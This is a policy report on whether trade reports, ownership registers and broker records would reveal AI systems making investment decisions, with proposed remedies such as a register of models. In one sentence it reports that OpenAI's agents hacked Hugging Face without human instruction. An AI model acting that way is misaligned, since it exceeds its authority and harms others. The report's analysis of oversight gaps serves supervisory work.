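The test on investment policy is unusually relevant because it concerns what a fund does with its money, not only who owns it. If Roy runs her hedge fund from Paris, she would probably be a beneficial owner even if she had none of her own money in it. But a fund's investment policy might be only to buy European shares and not borrow. As with her fund filings, Roy's entry in the register would be the same whether she or a language model picked the shares.

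### What each register now contains

#### The United States: from 32 million companies to 20,000

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to end the use of anonymous shell companies. The Act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024 and was supposed to cover about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

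Court orders interrupted it within a year. In March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing the Act against American citizens and companies, and FinCEN then exempted all domestic companies. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the US still had to report. There were about 20,000 of them, or roughly one for every 1,600 companies originally covered.

FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information Americans had already reported. Foreign companies must still report their owners, but only those who are not American.

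The rule for foreign funds matters most for AI-run vehicles. A fund set up abroad and registered in a US state has to report a non-American with substantial control over it. Bisanz and colleagues explain that if Americans hold all the control, the fund doesn't have to name anyone. A Cayman fund run from New York could easily be in this position.

The original rules wouldn't have helped much with large American funds either, because they exempted SEC-registered investment advisers and the funds those advisers run and list on Form ADV. The 2025 exemption mostly removed information about smaller vehicles, which also file the least elsewhere.

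In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that the Corporate Transparency Act was within Congress's powers and didn't on its face violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases about the Act on the first day of its 2026 term. So Congress may require companies to provide ownership information, but the Treasury has chosen not to collect most of it.

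A lawsuit in an Oregon court now challenges the Treasury's authority to make that choice. *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules* (Singh, 2026) reports that a group of mostly Democratic-led states sued on 27 October 2026, arguing that "the executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking". The states say the rule exempts more than 99.9% of the companies that Congress meant to cover, which matches FinCEN's numbers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had defended the rule, saying it removed a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners without compromising national security.

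The states also asked the court to stop FinCEN from deleting data while the case continues. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started. If the states win, domestic companies might have to report again, and FinCEN might have to collect millions of records a second time.

For now, American investigators have to rely more on banks and other financial institutions, which must still identify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. Since February 2026, these institutions have not had to identify the owners again each time an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt what they were told or their own risk procedures require it. Morrison Foerster says FinCEN still has to revise these rules. The information is also spread across institutions, so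 an investigator has to know which one to ask, as with customers' names in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

#### The EU: authorities can look, but the public mostly can't

EU countries have central ownership registers, and for a few years EU law required them to be open to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement. It held that letting anyone look up a company's owners seriously interfered with the owners' privacy and went further than strictly necessary to fight money laundering.

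The ruling affects outsiders more than a supervisor that suspects a particular company, because authorities can still use the registers. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists, campaign groups and academics whose work is connected with preventing money laundering or related crimes. EU countries had until July 2026 to put these access rules into national law. A researcher who wants to know which companies an AI runs, but has no reason to suspect a crime, might not qualify.

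The new regulation should make the registers more reliable, because companies will have to report changes within 28 days and check their information at least once a year. Each entry will include the owner's date of birth, nationality, identity document number and the kind of control they have, none of which could describe software.

#### Britain: checking that people are real

The British register is public, but for years Companies House published most of what companies sent it without checking it. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found more than 4,000 people with significant control whose listed dates of birth made them under two years old.

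Since 18 November 2025, a new company's directors have had to verify their identity before it can register. People with significant control must do so within 14 days of the company's creation. Existing companies had about a year to comply. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), around 90% of live companies have now done so, and the registrar has verified more than 12 million appointments. (One person can hold several.)

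*Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that on 11 November, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their annual confirmation statement, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. The government's Insolvency Service brought its first prosecutions in September, as it announced in *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026).

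The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and found 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Comparing the corrections with the 12 million appointments doesn't give an error rate for ownership, because verification shows only that Marie Roy exists and that the person using her name is her. It can't show that she controls the company, or that nobody else does.

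An AI agent could fill in a company registration form, and before November 2025 it could have listed a director it had invented. An invented director should now fail identity verification.

### A director who follows an AI's instructions

Suppose Roy and four former colleagues each own 20% of a company that trades shares with their own money. They have no agreement about how to vote. Roy is the only director, and she follows a language model's output in every decision, including which shares to buy and how much to borrow. The owners chose the model together, and nobody outside the company can change the model's instructions.

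| Where the company is registered | What the register shows |
|---|---|
| Britain | Roy as a director with a verified identity, and a statement that nobody has significant control |
| An EU country, from July 2027 | A statement that there is no beneficial owner, with reasons, and Roy's details as a senior manager |
| The US | No ownership report |
| Abroad, but also registered to do business in a US state | Roy as someone with substantial control, because she is a senior officer; if she counts as a US person, no named owner |

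These entries are all true, since no individual has a large enough stake and Roy is the director. They are also legally complete, because the law doesn't require any information about software. But they don't show who or what makes the decisions.

The EU entry is perhaps the most informative, since it states that no human controls the company through ownership or by other means. It is still very weak evidence that an AI is in control. Any company with five equal owners and a hired manager could make the same statement, and Roy's company could truthfully give its five equal owners as the reason. If Roy owned all the shares, the British and EU registers would correctly name her as the owner, so even this clue would be missing.

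The entries would be false if an outside investor rewrote the model's instructions every week and Roy had promised to act on all of the model's outputs. The investor would then control the company through the model, so a statement that the company had no beneficial owner would be wrong. The company's trades and Roy's behaviour might look the same with or without the investor. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need the model's instructions, the record of who changed them, and Roy's agreement with the investor.

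The British entry is arguably misleading even in the original example, because someone who sees Roy listed as the only director would naturally assume that she runs the company. One of the registrar's statutory objectives is that its records should not create "a false or misleading impression to members of the public", according to Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024). But this objective applies to the registrar, and the register records who holds the office of director, not how directors make decisions.

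British law regulates Roy's conduct more than her register entry. The Companies Act requires directors to exercise independent judgment. A director can take advice, including from software, but one who obeys a model without thinking is probably breaching that duty. The Act also recognises "shadow directors", people or companies whose instructions the directors are accustomed to following. The model behaves like a shadow director but can't legally be one because it isn't a legal person, so Roy remains responsible.

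### Could a company have no human in control at all?

Roy can at least refuse, but some legal scholars have asked whether a company could exist with no human who has that power.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could control a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form whose owners are called members. An LLC's operating agreement sets most of the rules for how the company makes decisions, and Bayern saw no reason why it couldn't tie those decisions to a program's output. He also argued that some LLC statutes allow a company to continue after its last member has left. The company would still be a legal person, able to own property and make contracts, but its actions would depend entirely on software.

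The program would use a legal person much as a human owner does, without becoming one itself. Bayern presented this largely as a consequence of how permissive the law had become, and as a possible way to accommodate autonomous systems without new legislation. He and several European colleagues later examined whether German, Swiss and British law allowed anything similar.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he claimed that algorithms could lawfully control most types of legal entity in most countries, not just American LLCs. He expected such entities to do best in crime and other antisocial activities, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also thought regulation would fail, because companies can easily move between jurisdictions, which compete to attract them.

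LoPucki also argued that governments, particularly in the US, can't tell who controls the companies they create, and so can't tell which ones have no human controller. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed three years later, partly addressed this by requiring most companies to name a human. Since FinCEN's exemption, the situation for American companies has again been close to the one he described. Even without the exemption, a company could have complied by naming a senior officer who followed an algorithm's output.

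#### Would courts and registries accept it?

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's argument. He argued that LLC statutes, read as a whole and in light of what legislators intended, don't give software a route to legal personhood.

A widely used American model statute dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 days in a row. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can change. A court might agree, since LLC law generally lets owners write their own terms. But those terms are an agreement among members, and it is odd to keep enforcing them when every member has gone. A judge who disliked the idea of a company continuing without members would have good grounds for treating it as dissolved, or for holding the person who set it up responsible for what it did.

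No court appears to have decided the point. I think Bayern's reading is plausible given the wording of some statutes, but that a court would be reluctant to adopt it if someone had lost money and there was no human to sue.

Britain and Germany have stricter rules. A British company must have at least one human director, who must now verify their identity. The managing director of a GmbH, Germany's standard private company, must also be human. These rules prevent a company from lawfully operating for long without a human in office, but they don't require that person to make the decisions.

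Even if a court upheld a memberless LLC, the company would also face practical problems. When American banks open an account for a company, they must normally identify a person with significant responsibility for managing it. The LLC might be able to hire someone for that role, and LoPucki expected algorithmic entities to contract with people for whatever they couldn't do themselves. The bank would then have the employee's name on file, but might never learn that a program was directing the employee.

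## What can regulators see when an AI agent trades through a retail account or on a blockchain?

An AI agent can trade without a fund or company if a customer connects it to an ordinary brokerage account. The broker knows who the customer is and often knows that an agent is connected. Regulators' own trading records generally don't show the agent, so regulators would have to ask the broker. On a public blockchain, anyone can see the trades, but there may be no broker who knows who made them.

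### How an agent reaches the market

Most agent services that brokers launched in 2026 use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that lets AI applications use outside tools. The broker runs a server with a fixed list of actions an agent may request, such as checking a balance, looking up a share price or placing an order.

Suppose Marie Roy wants the language model Claude to trade her savings. According to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, she would select the broker in Claude's list of connectors, log in on the broker's screen and authorise access to her account. Claude never receives her password. To buy ten shares, it sends a request over the connection she authorised.

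The broker has already verified Roy's identity, as it must for any customer. It can tell which requests came through the connection, and often which AI application sent them. Its server also handles the agent's lookups through that connection, so if Claude checked the prices of 40 companies and then bought one, the broker could have a record of all 40 checks. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the US order database, would start with the order. But the broker wouldn't see Claude's reasoning or anything it read elsewhere.

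Some connections reveal less. A customer can run the connecting software on their own computer with an access key from the broker. The key links each order to the customer, but not necessarily to a particular model. Interactive Brokers warns that agents working through a web browser get full control of the account, without the usual limits. Their orders would presumably look much like the customer's own.

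### Which brokers let agents trade

TradeStation opened accounts to Claude in January 2026, the first US broker to run such a server. By November, seven of the 14 US brokers that Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, reviewed had one. They differ in how much the customer has to do:

| Broker | Must the customer approve each order? |
|---|---|
| TradeStation | Yes |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes by default, but eligible customers can let the agent trade alone in a separate partition of the account |
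| Webull | Yes through Webull's own server, no through software on the customer's computer |
| Moomoo | Only if the customer chooses to |
| Robinhood | Only if the customer turns approvals on; the agent trades in a separate account |
| tastytrade | No, but each order must pass an automated check |
| Public | No; for automated strategies, the customer approves the strategy once |

The tastytrade check shows why a "confirmed" order in a broker's log might not mean that a person confirmed it. Before placing an order, the agent must do a dry run, which produces a token that is valid for 60 seconds and only for that order. This stops the agent from testing an order for one share and then sending one for a thousand. But the agent obtains and uses the token itself, and tastytrade says this isn't human approval.

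Interactive Brokers' default setting could produce better evidence of supervision. The agent's draft trades appear under a separate tab, labelled with the AI application that wrote them, and the customer either rejects each one or reviews and submits it. If the broker keeps the rejected drafts and the timestamps, an investigator could see whether Roy ever refused a trade and how long she took to decide.

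Brokers elsewhere are also opening accounts to AI assistants. In August, Germany's Scalable Capital began letting customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and told Reuters it was the first bank in Europe to open its platform to major AI assistants, according to Fortune (2026). Finance Magnates' *Monex Lets Clients Access Brokerage Accounts Through AI Using MCP* reports that the Japanese broker lets customers view account information through AI. Interactive Brokers, however, isn't currently accepting new British customers for autonomous trading.

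Many of these agents may rely on the same few models. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* counted ten launches by June. Claude was named in nine of them, ChatGPT in five and Grok in three. Brokers' connection records could help show how many customers use the same AI application.

### What reaches the regulator

Robinhood's design probably makes agent trading easiest to find. Each customer's agent has its own account, and brokers give every account a code in the Consolidated Audit Trail. A regulator could therefore ask Robinhood which accounts are for agents and look up all their orders. The list would include customers who approve every trade, so it would not identify the accounts where an AI decides alone.

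The American broker tastytrade's server tags every order an agent submits through it, and the agent can't remove the tag. The tag is the broker's own, so a regulator would have to ask tastytrade for it. India, by contrast, requires a tag on every order that arrives through a broker's programming interface.

The CAT's ALG code and CME's automated marker wouldn't help regulators much in identifying an AI agent, because neither distinguishes one from a simple program. European trade reports would show even less. If a Scalable Capital customer lets Claude pick a share, the report should name the customer as the buyer and leave the investment decision field blank, just as it would if the customer had picked the share.

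Asking the broker might not reveal who made the decision either. Robinhood tells customers in its *Agentic Trading overview* that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". This clearly assigns responsibility to the customer, but it would be wrong as a description of what happened if the customer told an agent to build a portfolio and never looked at it.

To find out what happened, an investigator would need the customer's instructions and a record of the agent's actions. Robinhood said at the service's launch in May that its support staff could compare the two in a dispute, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Robinhood planned to log prompts, outputs and actions for an agent inside its own app, according to its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing an early version. The terms for customers may differ. When a customer uses an outside agent, the conversation takes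 place in another company's app, so the broker may have only the resulting requests.

### What supervisors have said about trading agents

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has said its existing rules apply to AI agents as they do to any other technology. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, published in January, created no new requirements.

FINRA gave more detailed advice in its 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that "limited auditability" may worsen the risks of agents that act with little human checking. It suggested that firms keep detailed activity logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification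 systems.

This advice seems to be about agents that brokers use in their own work. A broker might keep its own agent away from trading systems while inviting customers to connect theirs, which is slightly odd. One justification is that a customer's agent can lose only that customer's money, while a broker's agent might affect every account. However, this doesn't address the risk of thousands of customers' agents selling at once.

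The SEC has said less about what brokers must do. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, spoke about "agentic finance" in September 2025 and called for commonsense guardrails, but warned against restrictions that could slow innovation, according to Charltons Quantum's *United States SEC Chairman Paul S. Atkins Highlights Role of Artificial Intelligence*.

In June 2026, House Democrats Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues sent SEC Chair Atkins 13 questions about AI agents in retail accounts. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended transaction logs and trade approvals, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wanted answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any.

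Registration affects what regulators can see as well as how customers are protected. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), it is unresolved whether a fully autonomous system that trades for a retail user gives "investment advice" under US law. If it does, its provider might have to register and file a public description of its methods. Otherwise, the provider could influence a great many trades without filing anything with the SEC.

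It is also unclear how to handle offences that require intent. Robinhood's test agreement made employees fully responsible for any manipulative trading by their agents, even if the employees didn't intend it. A contract like this can establish who bears the losses without proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. The lawyer Joseph Hall raised the problem of intent after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face without human instruction. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, he asked what could substitute for intent if no person was behind a financial crime.

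### Crypto-assets: visible trades, unknown traders

On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, a trader needs only a wallet, which is software that holds a secret key. The key controls an address, a string of letters and numbers, and anyone can create one without giving a name. An AI agent that has the key can sign a transaction just as a person can.

Anyone can see a transaction on a blockchain, including the address, the amount and the time. That is more than the public can see about a share trade. But the address doesn't identify the customer. One person can have many addresses, and one address can hold many people's money. If the money came from a regulated exchange, a supervisor can ask that exchange whose it was.

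#### What regulated crypto firms must record

Large crypto exchanges usually record their customers' trades in their own databases, so outsiders see only deposits and withdrawals. Supervisors therefore depend on the firms' records, as they do with shares.

The EU's rule for crypto firms is much like its rule for share trades. Article 8 of Delegated Regulation 2025/1140, reproduced in Springlex's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), requires a firm to identify in its records the person or algorithm within the firm that decides to buy or sell a crypto-asset, either for the firm itself or for a client who has given it discretion. According to the regulation's recitals, this should help supervisors detect market abuse, including through algorithmic trading.

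If a person and an algorithm both take part in an investment decision, the crypto rule requires the firm to record whichever had primary responsibility. The equivalent rule for shares doesn't mention joint decisions.

Otherwise the crypto rule has the same limits as the one for shares. For example, if Roy's own agent sends orders to a crypto exchange, the exchange doesn't have to record the agent as the decision-maker. Also, the regulation concerns records firms keep, not daily reports to a supervisor.

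#### Venues without a firm

On a decentralised venue, smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, carry out the trades. Article 8 applies to firms, so if no firm is involved, nobody has to keep the record. The EU's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, doesn't cover services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, but it doesn't define "fully decentralised" precisely.

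American rules have a similar problem. They divide the industry into brokers, exchanges, clearing agencies and other categories, but Atkins (2026) pointed out in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that a single program can now execute a trade, manage the collateral, run a trading strategy and settle the transaction within seconds.

### Alpha Arena: six language models with real money

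In autumn 2025 the research company Nof1 ran a public trial called Alpha Arena on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange for crypto derivatives. It gave six language models $10,000 each, and they traded with "zero human intervention", according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models received the same prompts and only numerical market data, so they couldn't read the news.

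The first season lasted just over a fortnight and ended on 3 November. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

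Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

These results are weak evidence of how well language models trade. Each model had one short run, so luck could easily have affected the ranking, and the companies have since released much stronger models. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said language models didn't handle this kind of data very well and planned another, more statistically rigorous round, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a separate trial in live currency markets, in which Qwen gained 9.9% but DeepSeek lost 15.1%.

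Anyone could follow the trades in Nof1's trial, but observers had to rely on Nof1's word that the traders were AI and that no person had intervened.

Without the announcement, an analyst might have noticed six addresses that each received $10,000 at about the same time and suspected a connection. The trades would have been much less help, because human traders also differ in style. Azhang thought each model had its own investing personality, and Protos reported that Claude rarely bet on falling prices while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so more often. Someone who saw only Claude's trades could have thought they were made by an optimistic person.

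### Ooki DAO: a defendant without managers

The CFTC, which oversees US derivatives markets, has won a case against Ooki DAO, an organisation with no conventional management. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain, usually by voting with digital tokens.

A company called bZeroX had launched the underlying trading program in 2019. It let anyone with an Ethereum wallet make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 the company handed control to the DAO, whose token holders could then vote to change the code, suspend trading or move users' funds. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected the handover to put the program beyond regulators' reach.

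The CFTC sued Ooki DAO in 2022. The DAO had no head office or director to send the papers to, so the CFTC used the help bot on Ooki's website and alerted members through their online forum. The court accepted this. Blockworks' *CFTC Legally Served Ooki DAO via Website Help Bot, Court Rules* noted that about 1,200 addresses held the token, while another site counted 103 members. The addresses were public, but it was unclear who was responsible.

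US derivatives law applies to any "person", which includes an association. The CFTC argued that people who voted with their tokens had voluntarily joined a group with a common purpose, and that the group was therefore an unincorporated association. The court agreed and allowed the CFTC to sue the DAO itself.

The CFTC won its case against Ooki DAO by default because nobody appeared for the DAO. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) imposed a $643,542 penalty for three violations, including running an unregistered trading platform. It also banned further violations and required the website to be taken down.

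The case shows that a regulator can act without first identifying a manager. But it is a limited precedent because the court took the CFTC's allegations as true and made no detailed findings of fact. The judgment didn't hold any member personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* adds that the court left unclear who would count as a member for liability purposes.

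The case settles even less about AI. The DAO's software carried out trades, but the court treated the human token holders as the ones in control. If an AI agent held tokens and voted, a court might count the person who controlled the agent as the member, provided someone could find that person. If software held all the voting tokens and no human controlled it, it is hard to see who would have formed the association. The case was also about operating a trading platform, so the court had no reason to ask whether a person or an AI chose the trades on it.

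## If an AI were running a fund today, which records would show it, and what would close the gaps?

In the four cases below, no record that a supervisor routinely receives would show that an AI was choosing the investments. The records would usually name a responsible company or person and sometimes show that a program was involved. For regulated firms, the most helpful additions would probably be a question in fund filings and a register of models. The main proposals would help much less with a family office or a company that trades only its own money.

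### Four AI-run businesses

Suppose the same language model picks every investment for four businesses, making about ten trades a week for each. In each business, someone approves the model's proposals without reading them. All four obey the law and file accurately.

An investment firm in Paris that trades its own money might report each trade with the code EQ0533 in the investment decision field. The French supervisor could then see that the firm attributes its decisions to an algorithm. The supervisor could ask the firm what EQ0533 is, and an honest reply would show whether it is an AI. The firm's annual self-assessment may already contain the answer, if the firm followed ESMA's advice to discuss AI there. But nothing in the trade reports would give the supervisor a reason to ask about this code rather than thousands of others. If the firm decided that the trader who approves the trades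 was primarily responsible for the decisions, the field would contain the trader's personal code instead.

Suppose an AI picks shares for a London fund manager that runs only its own funds and sends its orders to a bank. The bank's report names the fund as the buyer and the manager as the firm that made the decision. The investment decision field is blank, and the execution field contains the code of the bank's own trading program. That code doesn't show that a machine picked the share, because the entry would be the same if a committee had picked it. The FCA authorises the manager and can demand its records, but it has no reason to ask. The bank probably couldn't help much, since it sees only the orders.

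If an employee of a New York family office typed an AI model's recommendations into a broker's website as ordinary limit orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail would record a customer code and no sign of an algorithm. If the office were large enough, it would also publish its holdings of US-listed shares on Form 13F. The broker could tell the SEC the office's name and who may trade for it, but not that a model chose the shares. The SEC doesn't routinely inspect family offices that are exempt from registration. An employee could tip off the SEC, but using an AI isn't an offence, so there would be little to report.

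A British company with five equal owners trades crypto-assets, and its only director signs whatever an AI model proposes. The company register shows the director's verified identity and a statement that nobody has significant control. The company has an account at an EU crypto exchange and a wallet that it uses on a decentralised exchange. The EU exchange has identified the company, but it has to record only decisions made within the exchange. Anyone can see the trades on the decentralised exchange, but they are linked only to a wallet address. An investigator might connect that address to the company if money had moved between the account and the wallet. The investigator would still need the director's computer, the AI supplier's logs or a confession to find the model.

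| | Who is named? | Does automation show? | Does AI show? | What would reveal the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris investment firm | The firm | Yes, as an algorithm code, unless the firm names the trader | No | A request to the firm, or an inspection |
| London fund manager | The fund and its manager | Only the bank's execution program | No | A request to the manager, or an inspection |
| New York family office | Nobody in the order database; the office on Form 13F if it is large enough | No | No | A formal investigation or a whistleblower; the broker could only identify the office |
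| British crypto company | The director on the register; only an address on the decentralised exchange | Perhaps in the EU exchange's connection logs | No | Seized records, the AI supplier's logs or a whistleblower |

The supervisors in Paris and London already have the powers they need, so they only need guidance on where to look. No financial supervisor routinely inspects businesses like the family office and the crypto company, so closing those gaps would require extending supervision to them.

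| Remedy | Paris firm | London manager | Family office | Crypto company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI marker in trade reports | Yes | Only if the manager has to report its trades | No | No |
| Register of models | Yes | Yes, if it covers fund managers | No | No |
| Filing question on who or what decides | Only if added to its notice of algorithmic trading | Yes | Only if added to Form 13F, and only for large offices | No |
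| Trade reports from fund managers | Already reports | Shows an algorithm, but not AI | No | No |
| Identifiers for AI agents | If the agent places the orders | If the agent places the orders | No, because a person types them in | Only where an exchange demands one |

All of these depend partly on honesty. Agent identifiers can be hard to forge, but they don't stop someone from trading without one.

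### An AI marker in trade reports

The simplest change would be to add a code to trade reports to show whether the algorithm behind a decision learned its behaviour from data. The code would identify EQ0533 as such an algorithm, but not a fixed stock-picking rule. Supervisors could then count the trades that firms attribute to AI, which none of the published surveys does.

Britain's new NPEX code, which marks a decision as human without naming the person, is a useful precedent. A similar code for AI wouldn't contain personal data and would reveal very little about a firm's strategy.

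Deciding which algorithms should carry the marker would be harder. The AFM uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Firms could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a simple regression with two inputs. A broad definition would cover nearly all the share and futures algorithms at the Dutch high-frequency firms that the AFM studied in 2022. A supervisor looking for language models that run funds would then have to search through millions of trades by programs that predict the next second's price.

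A narrower marker could apply only where a model chooses the investment, not where it supplies a forecast to a rule that people wrote. This is closer to what a supervisor wants to know, but firms could easily avoid it. The Paris firm could have its model score 500 companies and add a rule to buy the ten highest-scoring ones. The rule would technically make the choice, although the model's scores would determine it.

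Firms also tend to fill in such markers badly if supervisors don't use them. The FCA is removing five indicators from trade reports, including one for short selling, because they are of limited use to supervisors. Firms agreed that data quality had been a problem. But the FCA is also adding yes/no fields that show whether the buyer or seller is the reporting firm's client, so it evidently accepts new fields when it has a clear use for them.

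Any new field would also work against the FCA's current effort to cut the cost of trade reports. A single marker would presumably cost a small fraction of the expected savings, but every reporting firm would have to change its systems, including those that have never used AI.

### A register of models

A register would list each model a firm uses to make investment decisions, with its designation, its supplier and the person in charge of it. A supervisor could look up EQ0533 instead of writing to the firm. If the register named the underlying model, it would also show when twenty firms relied on the same one, which their separate algorithm codes can't show.

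Many firms could build on the inventories they already keep of their algorithms. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that some include these in their management reports. But the inventories would need more detail for models that change. The AFM suggests that firms using self-learning algorithms should at least document model versions, retraining, changes to the model's objective and human interventions.

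This last item could help distinguish real supervision from rubber-stamping. If the Paris firm's log listed 500 proposals in a year and no interventions, the supervisor could ask the approving trader to explain a few of the proposals.

Firms would worry about secrecy, as they did when the CFTC proposed giving its staff easier access to source code, but a register needn't contain any code. Competitors would learn little from a leaked entry such as "chooses European shares; based on a commercial language model; version 4, since June", though a list of every firm's models could help an attacker choose targets. Firms could keep the full records themselves and send the supervisor only the designation and the names of the underlying model and the supplier.

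A dishonest firm could leave a model out. Supervisors could discourage this by checking randomly chosen firms against their supplier contracts, software and logs. If they checked one firm in ten each year, a firm that lied would have about a 41% chance of being checked within five years. A firm could also misdescribe its AI by accident. The AFM warns that language models used to prepare regulatory reports may fill gaps in the data with plausible but incorrect details.

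Rule-makers would have to decide whether the register covered fund managers. Fund managers are already authorised, so including the London manager should be fairly straightforward. The family office and the crypto company have no comparable supervisor to send a register to.

### A question in fund filings

Britain could add a question about AI to its fund reports while it is redesigning them. The FCA's *Fund Reporting for Asset Management Entities (FRAME)* (2026) proposed a single framework for the reports that managers file on their funds. The consultation closed on 22 September, and the FCA plans to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and have the system fully in place in 2028.

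Every fund would complete a basic set of questions, with extra sections for some types of fund. In the part on strategy, each fund would give its type, its investment strategy (such as equities) and its main currency. The London manager could answer all of this correctly without mentioning its model.

A better question would ask what percentage of the fund's assets are in investments that a program selected. The form could then ask how many of the program's proposals staff rejected or changed during the period. These questions don't require a definition of AI, but they would also capture funds that use simple formulas. The supervisor could ask a follow-up question only of funds that reported a high percentage. The number of rejections would also be a rough guide to human involvement, although a manager could reject a few proposals at random to look attentive.

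The FCA has proposed asking larger funds whether they use distributed ledger technology, the technology behind blockchains, for their registers of investors, so that it can monitor new ways of running funds. The same reasoning would support a question about AI. Some people argue that financial rules should be technology-neutral, meaning that they should apply in the same way whatever tools a firm uses. This is a good principle for rules on conduct, since manipulation does the same harm whether a person or a program is behind it, but it is a less convincing reason not to ask funds about AI.

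The question about distributed ledgers would apply only to funds above £500 million, which are about 9% of those covered. A question about AI would work better in the basic set of questions. The EU funds that ESMA classed as AI-driven were on average much smaller than £500 million, so a question with the same threshold would probably miss most of them.

The answers would be much more useful combined with trade reports. The FCA plans to use LEIs to link fund reports to other data, including transaction reports. If the London manager stated that a program selected all of a fund's investments, the FCA could search for that fund's LEI in banks' reports and find its trades, even though the investment decision field was blank. The search would miss trades made through foreign brokers that don't have to report in Britain.

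Adding one or two questions to an existing form should cost a firm much less than the £3,400 or so that the FCA estimates a regulatory report currently costs. But the FCA wants to cut the reporting burden on fund managers by 75% overall. Simpler fund reports account for a large share of the savings from its wider reforms, according to the FCA's *Streamlined rulebook to save asset managers £128m a year*.

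The FCA would also have to justify any new question. In advice published by the FCA (2026), the panel that reviews its cost-benefit analyses told it to explain more clearly how the new reports would remedy the harms it had identified. Wanting to know how many funds use AI probably wouldn't meet that standard, but a plan to ask the 50 funds with the least human involvement how they would stop their models in a crisis might.

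### Trade reports from fund managers

If the London manager had to file its own transaction reports, EQ0533 would appear in the investment decision field, as it does for the Paris firm. The FCA would learn that an algorithm had picked the shares, but would still need a marker, a register or a letter to the manager to find out that the algorithm was a language model.

Industry groups oppose broader reporting. MFA (2026), a trade body for hedge funds and other alternative investment managers, wanted the FCA to exempt even the portfolio managers that now file transaction reports. It argued that only a full exemption would deal with the fixed costs of reporting systems and staff. AIMA also opposed extending the reporting duty to fund managers' other investment services.

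AIMA's argument that the FCA can ask for managers' records is fairly strong when the FCA is investigating a particular trade, but weaker when the FCA doesn't know which manager to ask, as in the London case. If the FCA granted the exemption that MFA wanted, trade reports would omit decisions by many more models.

The FCA rejected the exemption. Its new rules still exclude firms that combine running funds with other investment services, but it is considering what those firms should report as part of its review of fund data. It proposes a short annual report on derivatives, borrowing and the assets the firms manage or advise on, which wouldn't show who or what chose each trade.

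Extending trade reporting is therefore an expensive way to find AI-run funds. It would be worthwhile if the FCA also wanted the data for other purposes, such as studying how particular algorithms trade. If it only wants to know which funds let a program choose their investments, asking them once a year and using LEIs to find their trades would be much cheaper.

### Identifiers for AI agents

Trade reports identify the firm and sometimes the algorithm, but they identify the algorithm by a code, such as EQ0533, that only the firm can interpret. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* would call this a local identifier, which works within one system, as opposed to a global identifier, which works anywhere on the internet. An identifier that every broker and regulator could recognise would be more useful for following an AI agent across markets.

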